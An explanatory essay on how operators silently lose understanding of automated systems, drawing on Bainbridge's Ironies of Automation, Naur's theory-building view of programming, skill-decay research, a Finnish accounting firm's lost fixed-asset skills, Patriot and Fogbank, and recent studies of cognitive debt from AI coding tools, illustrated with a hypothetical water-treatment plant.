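# Detecting silent loss of operators' understanding of complex automated systems

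## What operators need to understand, and why normal output can hide its loss

Silent loss of understanding is a decline in what people know about an automated system they are responsible for, while the system's usual output and quality figures look normal. By the early 1980s, engineers and psychologists were writing about this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. More recently, the same concern has come up in software teams that use AI to write code. Because the automation does the routine work well, operators rarely need to use what they know, and nobody notices the loss until the automation fails and someone has to take over.

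An operator here is anyone who has to supervise, maintain, check or take over an automated system. Examples include a control room technician, an airline pilot, a doctor who reads a machine's diagnosis, an accountant who signs off figures that software computed and an engineer on call for a program. Understanding means knowing how the system works well enough to predict and explain its behaviour, diagnose a fault and choose an action. Someone who can recite the manual but cannot say which pump to stop lacks this understanding.

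A hypothetical water-treatment plant has 20 operators and takes its water from a river. Its control software doses coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump and settle, and raises the dose when the water leaving the settling tanks is cloudy. The plant has 200 disturbances a year, such as storms, stuck valves and faulty sensors. The software handles 99% of them, leaving 2 a year for the operators. Some operators dosed coagulant by hand before the software was installed, but the rest have only watched the software do it.

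### Four ways to fail on the same night

Heavy rain washes silt into the river at the hypothetical plant. The water turns cloudy, and the controller correctly adds coagulant. But this coagulant is acidic, the storm water can neutralise little acid, and the coagulant works badly when the water is too acidic. Past a certain point, each extra dose makes the water cloudier, and the controller responds by adding more. The remedy is to reduce the dose and add lime.

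An operator who lacks understanding does not know that the dose changes the acidity, so he may have every reading in front of him and still see no reason to step in. An examiner can test for this by giving him all the readings and plenty of time, then asking what will happen if the dose goes up again, and why. Being quick at the controls or having been on shift all night will not help him answer.

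An operator may know exactly what to do but lack the manual skill to do it well. For example, dosed water takes a long time to reach the outlet, so an impatient operator corrects twice and overshoots. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. She adds that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A simulator run in which the examiner tells the operator the remedy beforehand would test the skill separately from the knowledge.

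An operator who knows the chemistry and has good manual skills can still lack situation awareness, which is knowledge of the system's present state. If she was called in ten minutes ago, she may not know that the acidity has been climbing since midnight or that one filter is out of service. Bainbridge calls this knowledge working storage and stresses that it takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An examiner can test situation awareness by blanking the screens in the middle of a run and asking for current values and trends. An operator who fails this test might get full marks on the chemistry the next morning, and a refresher course in chemistry would not help her.

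The remaining failure is automation bias, which means following an automated aid's wrong advice or missing a problem the aid fails to flag. Suppose the screen wrongly recommends a higher dose and the operator complies, although the acidity reading is in plain view. He might have solved the problem correctly without the recommendation. A review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the bias in both naive and expert users and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Good understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator will avoid the bias, so a test has to compare the same person's answers with and without the bad advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use the term more narrowly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, applying it only to wrong advice and treating missing advice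 as a matter of complacency.

The plant's incident log would record all four cases identically, as too high a dose and water out of limits. A full rehearsal of the storm would not distinguish them either if the examiner scored only the result.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was writing a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in the United States. Investigators named operator errors among its causes. Strauch (2017) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for people to be removed from such systems altogether. Bainbridge thought this would backfire. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes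 wrong.

Operators who take over in an unfamiliar situation have to work out a new strategy on the spot, which they can do only if they know the process well enough. How efficiently they retrieve that knowledge depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge illustrates this by asking readers to think of a subject in which they once passed a school exam and which they haven't thought about since. At the invented plant, 20 operators share 2 disturbances a year, with one operator handling each, so each operator handles an average of one real case every ten years.

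Classroom teaching alone cannot give operators the knowledge they need. According to Bainbridge, this knowledge develops only through use, with feedback about whether it worked. Operators who are taught the theory without suitable practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning. They will probably not remember much of it either, because it isn't connected to the rest of the task.

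These two points imply a delay, which explains much of why the loss goes unnoticed. Former manual operators bring what they learned by hand into the automated control room. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant can therefore run well for years on knowledge that nobody is replacing. When the veterans at the invented plant retire, its output figures will not change immediately.

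Automation can also hide the fault itself. A controller counteracts changes in the variable it controls, so it can "camouflage" a developing failure until the trend is beyond control. Early in the storm, the treated water at the invented plant stays within limits because the dose keeps rising. The water shows no sign of trouble, but an operator who understands the loop would watch the dose. Bainbridge wanted the automatic system to monitor for unusual changes of this kind and thought its failures should be obvious. She doubted that making operators keep a log, the traditional remedy for inattention, would help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

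She ends this part of the paper with what she calls "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of experience controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work, but those who rarely need to step in get almost none. This investment is hard to justify to a finance director, because a quiet year looks like a reason to cut training.

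Bainbridge's short paper is an argument, supported at some steps by other people's studies. The school examination example appeals to common experience, and the point about later generations is a concern that she passes on. She does not give a rate at which process knowledge fades or measure a workforce before and after automation. Strauch mentions an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that bears on one part of the case. In it, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated version. But the experiment concerned noticing a fault when it happens, and does not show what happens to knowledge over ten years. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to look for a decline in operators' knowledge in any highly automated plant, but does not establish that one has occurred.

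### Maintaining software: Naur's account

People who maintain software face a version of this problem, in which the "process" they must understand is a program text that somebody wrote. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which activity in the world each part of the text corresponds to, and why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

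Naur's chief evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group built it, and a second group took it over to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases it proposed extensions that ignored facilities discussed at length in the documentation and would have wrecked the structure with patches. The first group spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

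His other case, which is closer to a control room, involves a company that sold a system of some 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The company's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the company's programmers easily solved.

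Naur therefore describes programs as living or dead. A program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may go on running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone requests a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. In the control room, the storm exposes the same kind of silent loss.

Both cases come from Naur's own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and he set up no comparison. Two such cases are not enough to support his strongest claim, that nobody can re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone. In the same passage, he moves to the milder view that re-establishing the theory is costly and may produce one that does not fit the program text.

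AI coding tools make the argument newly relevant, because a team can now have a working program whose theory nobody ever built. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that shipped features quickly until week eight of the semester, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but no one on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls the erosion of a team's shared understanding "cognitive debt". She adds that no single person has to understand the whole system, provided that the team members between them understand enough to change it safely. This applies well beyond software, but in a control room "the team" has to mean the people on shift. If the only operator at the invented plant who knows about the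 acid works days, no one on the night shift knows about it.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, and found repeated accounts of cognitive debt building up unnoticed behind working code and passing tests. The writers chose to discuss the problem, many in reply to a post by Storey, so their accounts cannot show how common it is.

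*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that demonstrates this more directly. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with the help of an AI chat. The experimenters accepted a solution only after it had passed their test suite. They then planted four errors in each piece and, without advance warning, asked the participants to find them. For comparison, everyone also searched for five errors in code they had never seen.

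| | Own code | Code written with AI help | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The AI-assisted work was better on the measures a manager would normally see. It passed the same tests and took about 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with nearly 25 by hand. The difference in comprehension became visible only when someone planted errors. Of the 33 participants who gave ratings, 18 had not noticed it either and rated their understanding of both pieces the same.

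The gap between participants' own code and AI-assisted code is modest, though, and may partly reflect memory of the text. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. Each task was also only one method long, and participants searched for errors soon after writing the code. The experiment therefore shows understanding that never fully formed, but it didn't test how operators forget over months.

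### How the yearly figures hide a decline

Managers at the invented plant look at one number, the share of disturbances that end without the treated water going out of limits. Write *a* for the share that the automation handles and *p* for the share of the remainder that operators handle successfully. Overall success is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*.

When *a* is 0.99, any change in *p* changes the total by only a hundredth as much. If the operators' success rate falls from 80% to 60%, they fail twice as often, but overall success falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%. A wet spring or a batch of bad sensors could cause a drop that small by itself.

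Counting failures is of limited help in detecting the decline. With 2 disturbances a year reaching the operators, the expected number of mishandled events rises from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. If mishandled events occur independently at a steady average rate (the Poisson model), the chance of a year with none falls from e^(−0.4), about 67%, to e^(−0.8), about 45%.

| | Operators at 80% | Operators at 60% | Better automation (99.9%), operators at 0% |
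|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances reaching operators per year | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Overall success | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Expected mishandled events per year | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a year without one | 67% | 45% | 82% |

Nearly half of all years after the decline have no mishandled events. Such a clean year is only about one and a half times as likely before the decline as after it, so it is weak evidence that operators have not declined. A year with a mishandled event is not much more informative, since one year in three has at least one even when operators handle 80% of events correctly. A plant that relied on its own accident record could therefore take a long time to detect the decline.

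In the last column, the plant has upgraded its automation to handle 99.9% of disturbances, and the operators have lost the ability to deal with any of the rest. Every figure in the column is better than when the operators were at their best. The plant is better off by this count, but the count ignores severity. It treats all disturbances as equal, although those that a very good controller can't handle are likely to be unusual. Bainbridge observed that when manual take-over becomes necessary, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average. One contaminated supply could outweigh a decade of small successes while barely changing the yearly percentage.

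### When the loss does not matter

Some losses are harmless, and a plant that tried to preserve everything its operators ever knew would waste their time. Tavantzis and colleagues adopt a working definition of cognitive debt that compares the understanding a person or team has with the understanding their present or future work requires. By this definition, losing knowledge that the work no longer requires creates no debt. If the invented plant scraps its chlorine-gas equipment for good, its operators can forget how to change a gas cylinder. But if the plant keeps the old equipment as a fallback, they still need that skill in case the new equipment breaks down.

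Loss of understanding also matters less where the system can stop safely without the operator's help. Bainbridge calls automatic shut-down the straightforward solution when shutting down is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Some failures, as in a pressurised-water reactor, develop within seconds, too fast for even an operator who understands the plant well to save it. Bainbridge holds that these failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

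The invented plant falls between these cases. Suppose it can close its intake and supply the town from a storage tank for twelve hours. If the river clears within that time, nobody on the night shift needs to know about the acid. But a storm can outlast the tank, and someone has to restart the plant after any shut-down. Bainbridge gives start-up as one example of work still done by hand in plants where normal running and shut-down are automatic.

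## How the understanding is lost

An examiner at the invented water-treatment plant asks all 20 operators why an extra dose of coagulant can make storm water cloudier. Three years ago twelve operators explained it correctly, and now only six do. Operators who used to dose by hand may have forgotten the chemistry because they no longer use it. Six of the people who knew may have retired, and their replacements never learned it. Or the plant may have changed to a less acidic coagulant, and half of the original twelve still give the old answer. The plant's managers need to know which of these happened, because a refresher course that helps someone who has forgotten will do little for someone who never understood the process, and it could make matters worse if it still teaches the old chemical.

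### Disuse

Knowledge that people do not use becomes harder to retrieve. Bainbridge's argument depends on this, but she gave no rate for it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) estimated one in a meta-analysis, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, went without practising it and were then retested. It expressed the loss as *d*, the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The loss was 0.01 within a day, which is practically nothing, and 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of people had scored higher at the start than the average person did after more than a year.

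People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more where the score depended on accuracy than where it depended on speed. They appeared to lose less when the retest closely resembled the training, or when they only had to recognise the right answer. Diagnosing the storm at the invented plant is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, and the average operator meets a real case once in ten years. A multiple-choice quiz in a familiar classroom would probably overstate the operators' ability to do this.

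The long and short intervals come from different studies of different tasks, so the figures do not show how one group's forgetting progressed. An operator who dosed by hand for fifteen years has also practised far more than someone fresh from a course, and may forget more slowly. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect a large loss over years of disuse, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting the loss in a particular control room.

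### The accountants who lost their software

One firm discovered the effect of disuse when its managers removed the automation. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Finnish company of nearly 1,000 people that does accounting for other businesses. Its accountants keep records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value every year. This loss, called depreciation, can differ between a client's books and its tax return. If nobody tracks the difference, it grows each year until it is very hard to trace. The tax authorities offer little practical guidance on filling in the forms, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

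The firm bought software that did nearly all of the work. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method. The software then calculated the figures for the books and the tax return, filled in a form identical to the tax office's own, and drafted answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. Users could also open a function that explained the calculations. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm used the software for over a decade, but the longer 2023 account of the case dates its introduction to 2008, which means seven years of use.

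In 2015 senior managers decided to run everything on one central accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. The old software had automatically entered the differences between book and tax depreciation. The accountants did not know this step existed, so nobody had been doing it, and they had not been able to ask for it in the new system either. According to the 2018 paper, people discussing the new package had left the function out as a "luxury feature". The firm had to hire consultants from the old supplier to trace the missing amounts, and one accountant believed it would otherwise have faced sanctions.

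The researchers found this by accident. They went to the firm in November 2016 to ask 13 accountants and managers about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the software. Over the next four years the researchers went back to the people most affected, and interviewed two managers at the software supplier and a specialist at the national association of accounting firms. In all they held 25 interviews with 16 people. In the follow-up interviews they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first, and they asked people about inconsistencies in their earlier statements.

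Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used the interviews to build a model of four feedback loops. They started from a template by the management writer Peter Senge, in which people treat a symptom and neglect its cause. They illustrate it with someone who relies on coffee instead of getting enough sleep.

| Loop | How it runs |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | The task is a burden, so accountants work through it attentively. Their skill grows after a delay, and the task becomes easier. |
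| Reliance | The task is a burden, so accountants hand it to the software. It becomes easier at once. |
| Individual skill erosion | Reliance makes accountants complacent. They pay less attention, their skill falls, and the task becomes harder for them, so they rely on the software more. |
| Organisational skill erosion | Reliance improves the firm's results. Managers become complacent and stop enforcing training, so accountants pay less attention and lose skill. |

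The first two loops compete, and reliance has the advantage because it brings relief immediately. The accountants gave up the attentive work of following each step of the calculation, keeping up with tax law and checking the finished report. They rarely opened the explanation function. One stopped listening during internal training on new rules because the supplier would put the rules into the software anyway. Another copied the drafted replies and sent them to the tax office without much thought. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanation function may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could consult it if they ever needed to.

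The staff had no reason to suspect a problem, because the software made no errors that they could see and the once routine queries from the tax office almost stopped. Their managers had some idea of the danger and had appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended the supplier's training and passed on what they learned. But the firm only encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training and never assessed their skills. The managers who chose the new system did not realise how much the old one did, or how far the accountants depended on it. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from and was surprised to hear that the source was the software's report.

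Recovery was slow and expensive. The accountants could still open old client records in the software, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and tried to work out how it had reached its figures. They read the tax rules and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases and had the accountants write instructions for future use. It also sent people to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The researchers describe a clear improvement by the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the software.

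Only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves, and they were looking back over several years. Nobody had tested them before the software arrived or while they were using it, so the study cannot show when the loss happened or how large it was. The accountants also wanted their automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. The missing entries are stronger evidence, since clients and the tax agency noticed their effects independently. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues derived the loops from the same interviews that the loops are meant to explain. They later showed the model to practising accountants, who found it relevant to their work, but that does not test whether the loops operate as drawn. The case shows convincingly that a competent firm can lose an essential skill and not notice for years, but it does not show how often this happens.

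If disuse is the cause, people who once did the task well do it worse the longer they have gone without practice. The examiner at the invented plant could therefore compare veterans by when they last dosed by hand. If those who did so last spring can explain the acid problem and those who last did so in 2019 cannot, the second group has probably forgotten.

### Understanding that never formed

Some of the accountants had little understanding to lose. Two joined the department at about the time the software arrived. They knew the standard cases but, unlike an older colleague, had never had to master the finer points. According to the 2018 paper, one accountant had not done fixed-asset work before the software arrived and so never had the manual skills. The software did the work from which she would have learned them.

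Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but had never worked with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All of them completed short coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without the assistant, on the parts of Trio they had just used.

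The group with AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The hand-coders had more practice at this because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or who kept giving it their errors to fix, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, about as well as the people who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and only a handful followed each pattern. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, or better programmers to begin with. The comparison between the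 two randomly assigned groups is more reliable, but it covers only one library and a quiz taken straight after the task. It doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the concern to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. They argue that beginners may never develop the knowledge they would need to step in. Even an experienced developer is a beginner when using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The paper is useful for pointing out that a job title is a poor guide to what a person has had the chance to learn, but it is a position paper that reviews other people's research and adds no data.

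The US Army faced the problem in a much more dangerous setting. Patriot is a missile-defence system whose computer tracks approaching objects and classifies them as friendly, unknown or hostile. In automatic mode it fires at threats unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each engagement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. In their other nine engagements the units intercepted ballistic missiles, so a crew that trusted the computer would usually have been right.

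Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how Patriot crews came to trust the system. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said that training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgement. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved firing on a misidentified aircraft. Human approval is of little use if the person has no independent way to judge the computer's answer.

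*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, offers a reason why crews might fail to learn even when they spend every shift with the system. In this account, as in Bainbridge's, the problem begins with the tasks that designers leave to the operator. If no clear logic connects these tasks, the operator cannot build a mental model, a working picture of how the system's inputs produce its outputs. Hawley and colleagues also reject the idea that automation reduces the need for training, because operators have to learn both automatic and manual operation and normally practise only one. They cite earlier advice that training will often have to begin with manual operation, so that operators have something to compare the automation with.

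The laboratory's team recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise it takes to operate Patriot on a modern battlefield. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reinforced this recommendation. But the training problem persisted when the Army introduced a new version of the Patriot software. Crews completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the performance objectives, so counting completed courses would not have revealed the problem.

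It is hard to say how much missing knowledge contributed to the 2003 losses. The Defense Science Board found a chain of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures. Nobody had tested beforehand whether the crews could classify a doubtful track by themselves, and an operator who cannot do so looks much like one who can but defers to the computer. The report by Hawley and colleagues reviews research on automation, so it cannot settle the question either.

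The Navy took the opposite approach with a similar system, AEGIS. Several sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A training manual also warned them that some of the equipment might not be working properly. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Manual practice may give operators the knowledge to override an automated system, but under stress they can also override it when it is correct.

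When operators never formed an understanding of the process, testing each of them over time will not show a decline. A newcomer at the invented plant who could not explain the acid problem in her first month will give the same poor answer every year. The gap appears when operators are compared by hiring date, because only those hired before the software arrived can explain the chemistry, however long the others have worked in the control room.

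### Departure of the people who knew

An organisation can lose knowledge when staff leave, even if nobody forgets anything. This happened in the United States with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. Factories stopped making Fogbank in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, it needed more of the material and found that it no longer knew how to make it. According to the US Government Accountability Office (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons*, this was because the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew how to produce the material had retired or left. The production problems cost about $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year.

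The engineers who rebuilt the process found that records alone would not have been enough. *Fogbank* (2009), in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, reports that they followed the historical process as closely as they could, but the new material at first differed from the old. They eventually traced the difference to an impurity in the original raw material. The product depended on this impurity, and modern purification removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known this, so they could not have written it down. The organisation discovered that they had not fully understood why their process worked only when it tried to restart production.

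The warheads in storage stayed the same while the people who could have made more Fogbank retired, so the stockpile did not reveal that the knowledge had been lost. Similarly, Naur's compiler kept running after the programmers who understood it had moved on. Fogbank differs from a running automated plant because it was not a case of automation and production had stopped, so there was no normal output to mask the loss.

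The accounting firm's key user disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the departure a critical loss of knowledge, because the firm had concentrated the training in that one job and the other accountants had stopped keeping up. This arrangement meant that one resignation could remove most of the firm's remaining understanding, though it had looked sensible while the software was running, when one informed person was enough to answer the occasional question.

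Departures can quickly leave shifts with no one who understands a problem. Suppose the invented plant puts two operators on each night shift, chosen at random from the 20. When twelve of the 20 understand the acid problem, the chance that neither operator on a given night understands it is (8/20) × (7/19), about 15%. If six of the twelve retire and are replaced by newcomers who have never learned the chemistry, the chance rises to (14/20) × (13/19), about 48%, even though the operators who stayed understand the plant as well as before.

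This cause shows up as a sudden drop in understanding on the date someone left, with no change in the people who remain. There may be a warning beforehand. Storey lists growing reliance on knowledge held by one or two people as a sign that a software team is losing its shared understanding. If everyone at the invented plant phones the same veteran whenever the river turns brown, the plant already has few people who could take over when he retires.

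### A system that changes faster than people relearn it

People's understanding of a system can also become outdated because the system changes, even if they stay and forget nothing. Tax law changed every year, so an accountant who remembered exactly how to prepare a return in 2008 would still have got some things wrong in 2015. Storey's term "cognitive debt" covers this process in software. In a follow-up to her first post, she defines it as the accumulated gap between a system's changing structure and what the team collectively understands about how and why it works. The gap can widen because the team understands less or because the system changes.

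A simple model separates the two. Imagine that the control software at the invented plant consists of 100 rules. Each month the supplier rewrites a share *c* of the rules that the operators understand, and the operators catch up on a share *r* of those they do not. The number of rules they are behind on stops growing when the two flows are equal, which happens when the share they do not understand is

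*c* / (*c* + *r*).

If the supplier rewrites 5% of the rules a month and the operators catch up on 20% of those they do not understand, the number they do not understand settles at 20 out of 100. If the supplier then starts using AI to write its code and makes changes four times as fast, *c* rises to 20% and the number settles at 50, even though the operators' memory, effort and jobs have not changed.

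These invented figures illustrate the worry that AI raises *c* without changing *r*. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents produce plans, intermediate steps and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. They cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures who wrote the code, not how closely engineers reviewed it before accepting it. It therefore suggests that the opportunity for cognitive debt has grown very quickly, but does not show how much debt there is.

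The direct evidence for cognitive debt so far is mostly testimony. Storey's example is the student team whose members could not explain their design. Her follow-up adds accounts from practitioners such as the programmer Simon Willison, who describe getting lost in their own projects and finding it harder to add features with confidence. Storey lists how to measure cognitive debt among the open research questions. Oertel and colleagues took measurements in their experiment, but they compared how well people knew code they had just written and did not follow a changing system. A convincing test would follow several teams for a year or more and record both how much of their system changed and how well they could explain it.

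Some of Storey's readers replied that the problem is just poor engineering, and that a team that writes clear specifications, reviews changes rigorously and documents its architecture should not lose track of its own system. Storey agrees in principle, but she answers that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately for its understanding to keep up, and that documents help only if people actively use them. In terms of the model, the critics say that a good team keeps *r* high and limits *c*, while Storey says that teams are under growing pressure to do neither. Which view is right about a particular team depends on what that team does when it is busy.

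Operators who have not kept up with changes to their system give confident answers that used to be correct. At the invented plant, they would describe the old coagulant accurately and recommend lime that the new one does not need. They would make most of their mistakes about the parts that changed most recently, while their answers about unchanged pumps and filters would be as accurate as before. In software, according to Storey, another sign is that people hesitate to make changes for fear of breaking something in a way they cannot foresee.

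### When automation leaves skills intact

Automation does not always have these effects. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study by Sayed, which found that employees who used an enterprise resource planning system, software that runs many of a company's processes together, did not lose skills. They also cite Orellana, who found that people who rely heavily on an information system know less about the task but more about the system, and that knowing the system can sustain their performance. Another study linked greater use of computers in public administration to higher demands on employees' technical skills and, more surprisingly, their social skills.

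Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the automation and the tasks. A program that suggests an answer leaves a person more to do than one that completes the whole process, and tasks in auditing and resource planning have little in common. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues offer another explanation, that a loss can stay hidden while the automation is running. A study that measures people only while they have their usual software could find that their performance is unchanged or better, and miss what would happen if the software stopped. Orellana's finding illustrates the difficulty. Knowing the system well is a real skill, and it may be all that an employee needs on a normal day, but at the accounting firm that knowledge lost most of its value once the system was gone.

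There is better evidence that people can learn while using automation, depending on how they use it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did about as well as those who worked without it, though the programmers who chose to ask may have differed from the others to begin with. At the accounting firm, one accountant pointed out that the hours saved by automation could go into understanding the subject more deeply, and the software had a function for this. But the accountants were busy and spent the time on other work.

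The accounting manager was frustrated that the firm had withdrawn the software without an equivalent replacement, but he also thought it might be a good return to basics, because his staff now had to understand the figures they signed. He still saw automation as the way forward, since profit margins were thin and manual fixed-asset work took up much of the accountants' time. The firm later tried to automate the more repetitive steps again while requiring its teams to keep the expertise themselves, which meant someone had to decide which parts of the work the accountants really needed to understand.

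## Deciding which knowledge to monitor

Any organisation that wants to detect a loss of understanding has to decide which knowledge to monitor, as the accounting firm did, because "understands the plant" is too vague to test. An examiner can test something specific, such as whether an operator knows why more coagulant sometimes makes storm water cloudier. To find such items, the organisation needs a list of failures and a few questions to ask about each.

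### Six questions about each failure

The list starts with the failures that people have to handle because the automation can't. For each one, someone writes down what operators must notice, diagnose and do, how much time they have, what information will still be available to them, and who has the knowledge now. The entry for the storm at the invented water-treatment plant might look like this.

| Question | Entry for the storm |
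|---|---|
| What must operators notice? | The dose and the cloudiness are rising together, and the water is becoming more acidic. |
| What must they diagnose? | The coagulant has used up the water's ability to neutralise acid, so each extra dose makes things worse. |
| What must they do? | Reduce the dose, add lime, and wait for the effect before correcting again. |
| How long do they have? | Two hours before cloudy water reaches the town, or twelve more if they close the intake and use the storage tank. |
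| What information will they have? | All the usual readings, plus a recommended dose that is wrong. |
| Who knows this now? | Six of the 20 operators. |

The time available to respond affects who needs to know what. Closing the intake gives the night shift enough time to phone one of the six, but an operator who sees nothing wrong won't do either. Every shift therefore needs someone who can notice the problem, but a colleague on call could diagnose it.

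The question about information matters most when the control computer fails and the screens go blank. Operators then have only hand-held meters and the jar test, in which they stir different doses into samples of river water and see which sample clears best. An operator who can diagnose the storm from a trend graph may be unable to do so without one.

Some entries then come off the list, such as the one for the chlorine-gas equipment, which the plant has scrapped. The entry for stopping the plant in a power cut also comes off, because the valves close by themselves, but the entry for restarting it stays.

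### Bringing out what nobody wrote down

Manuals are a sensible place to start, since asking experts for basic definitions wastes their time, but manuals leave a lot out. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who judged fog by counting how many floors she could see of the buildings towards the city centre. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that a formal operating procedure would hardly include such a rule.

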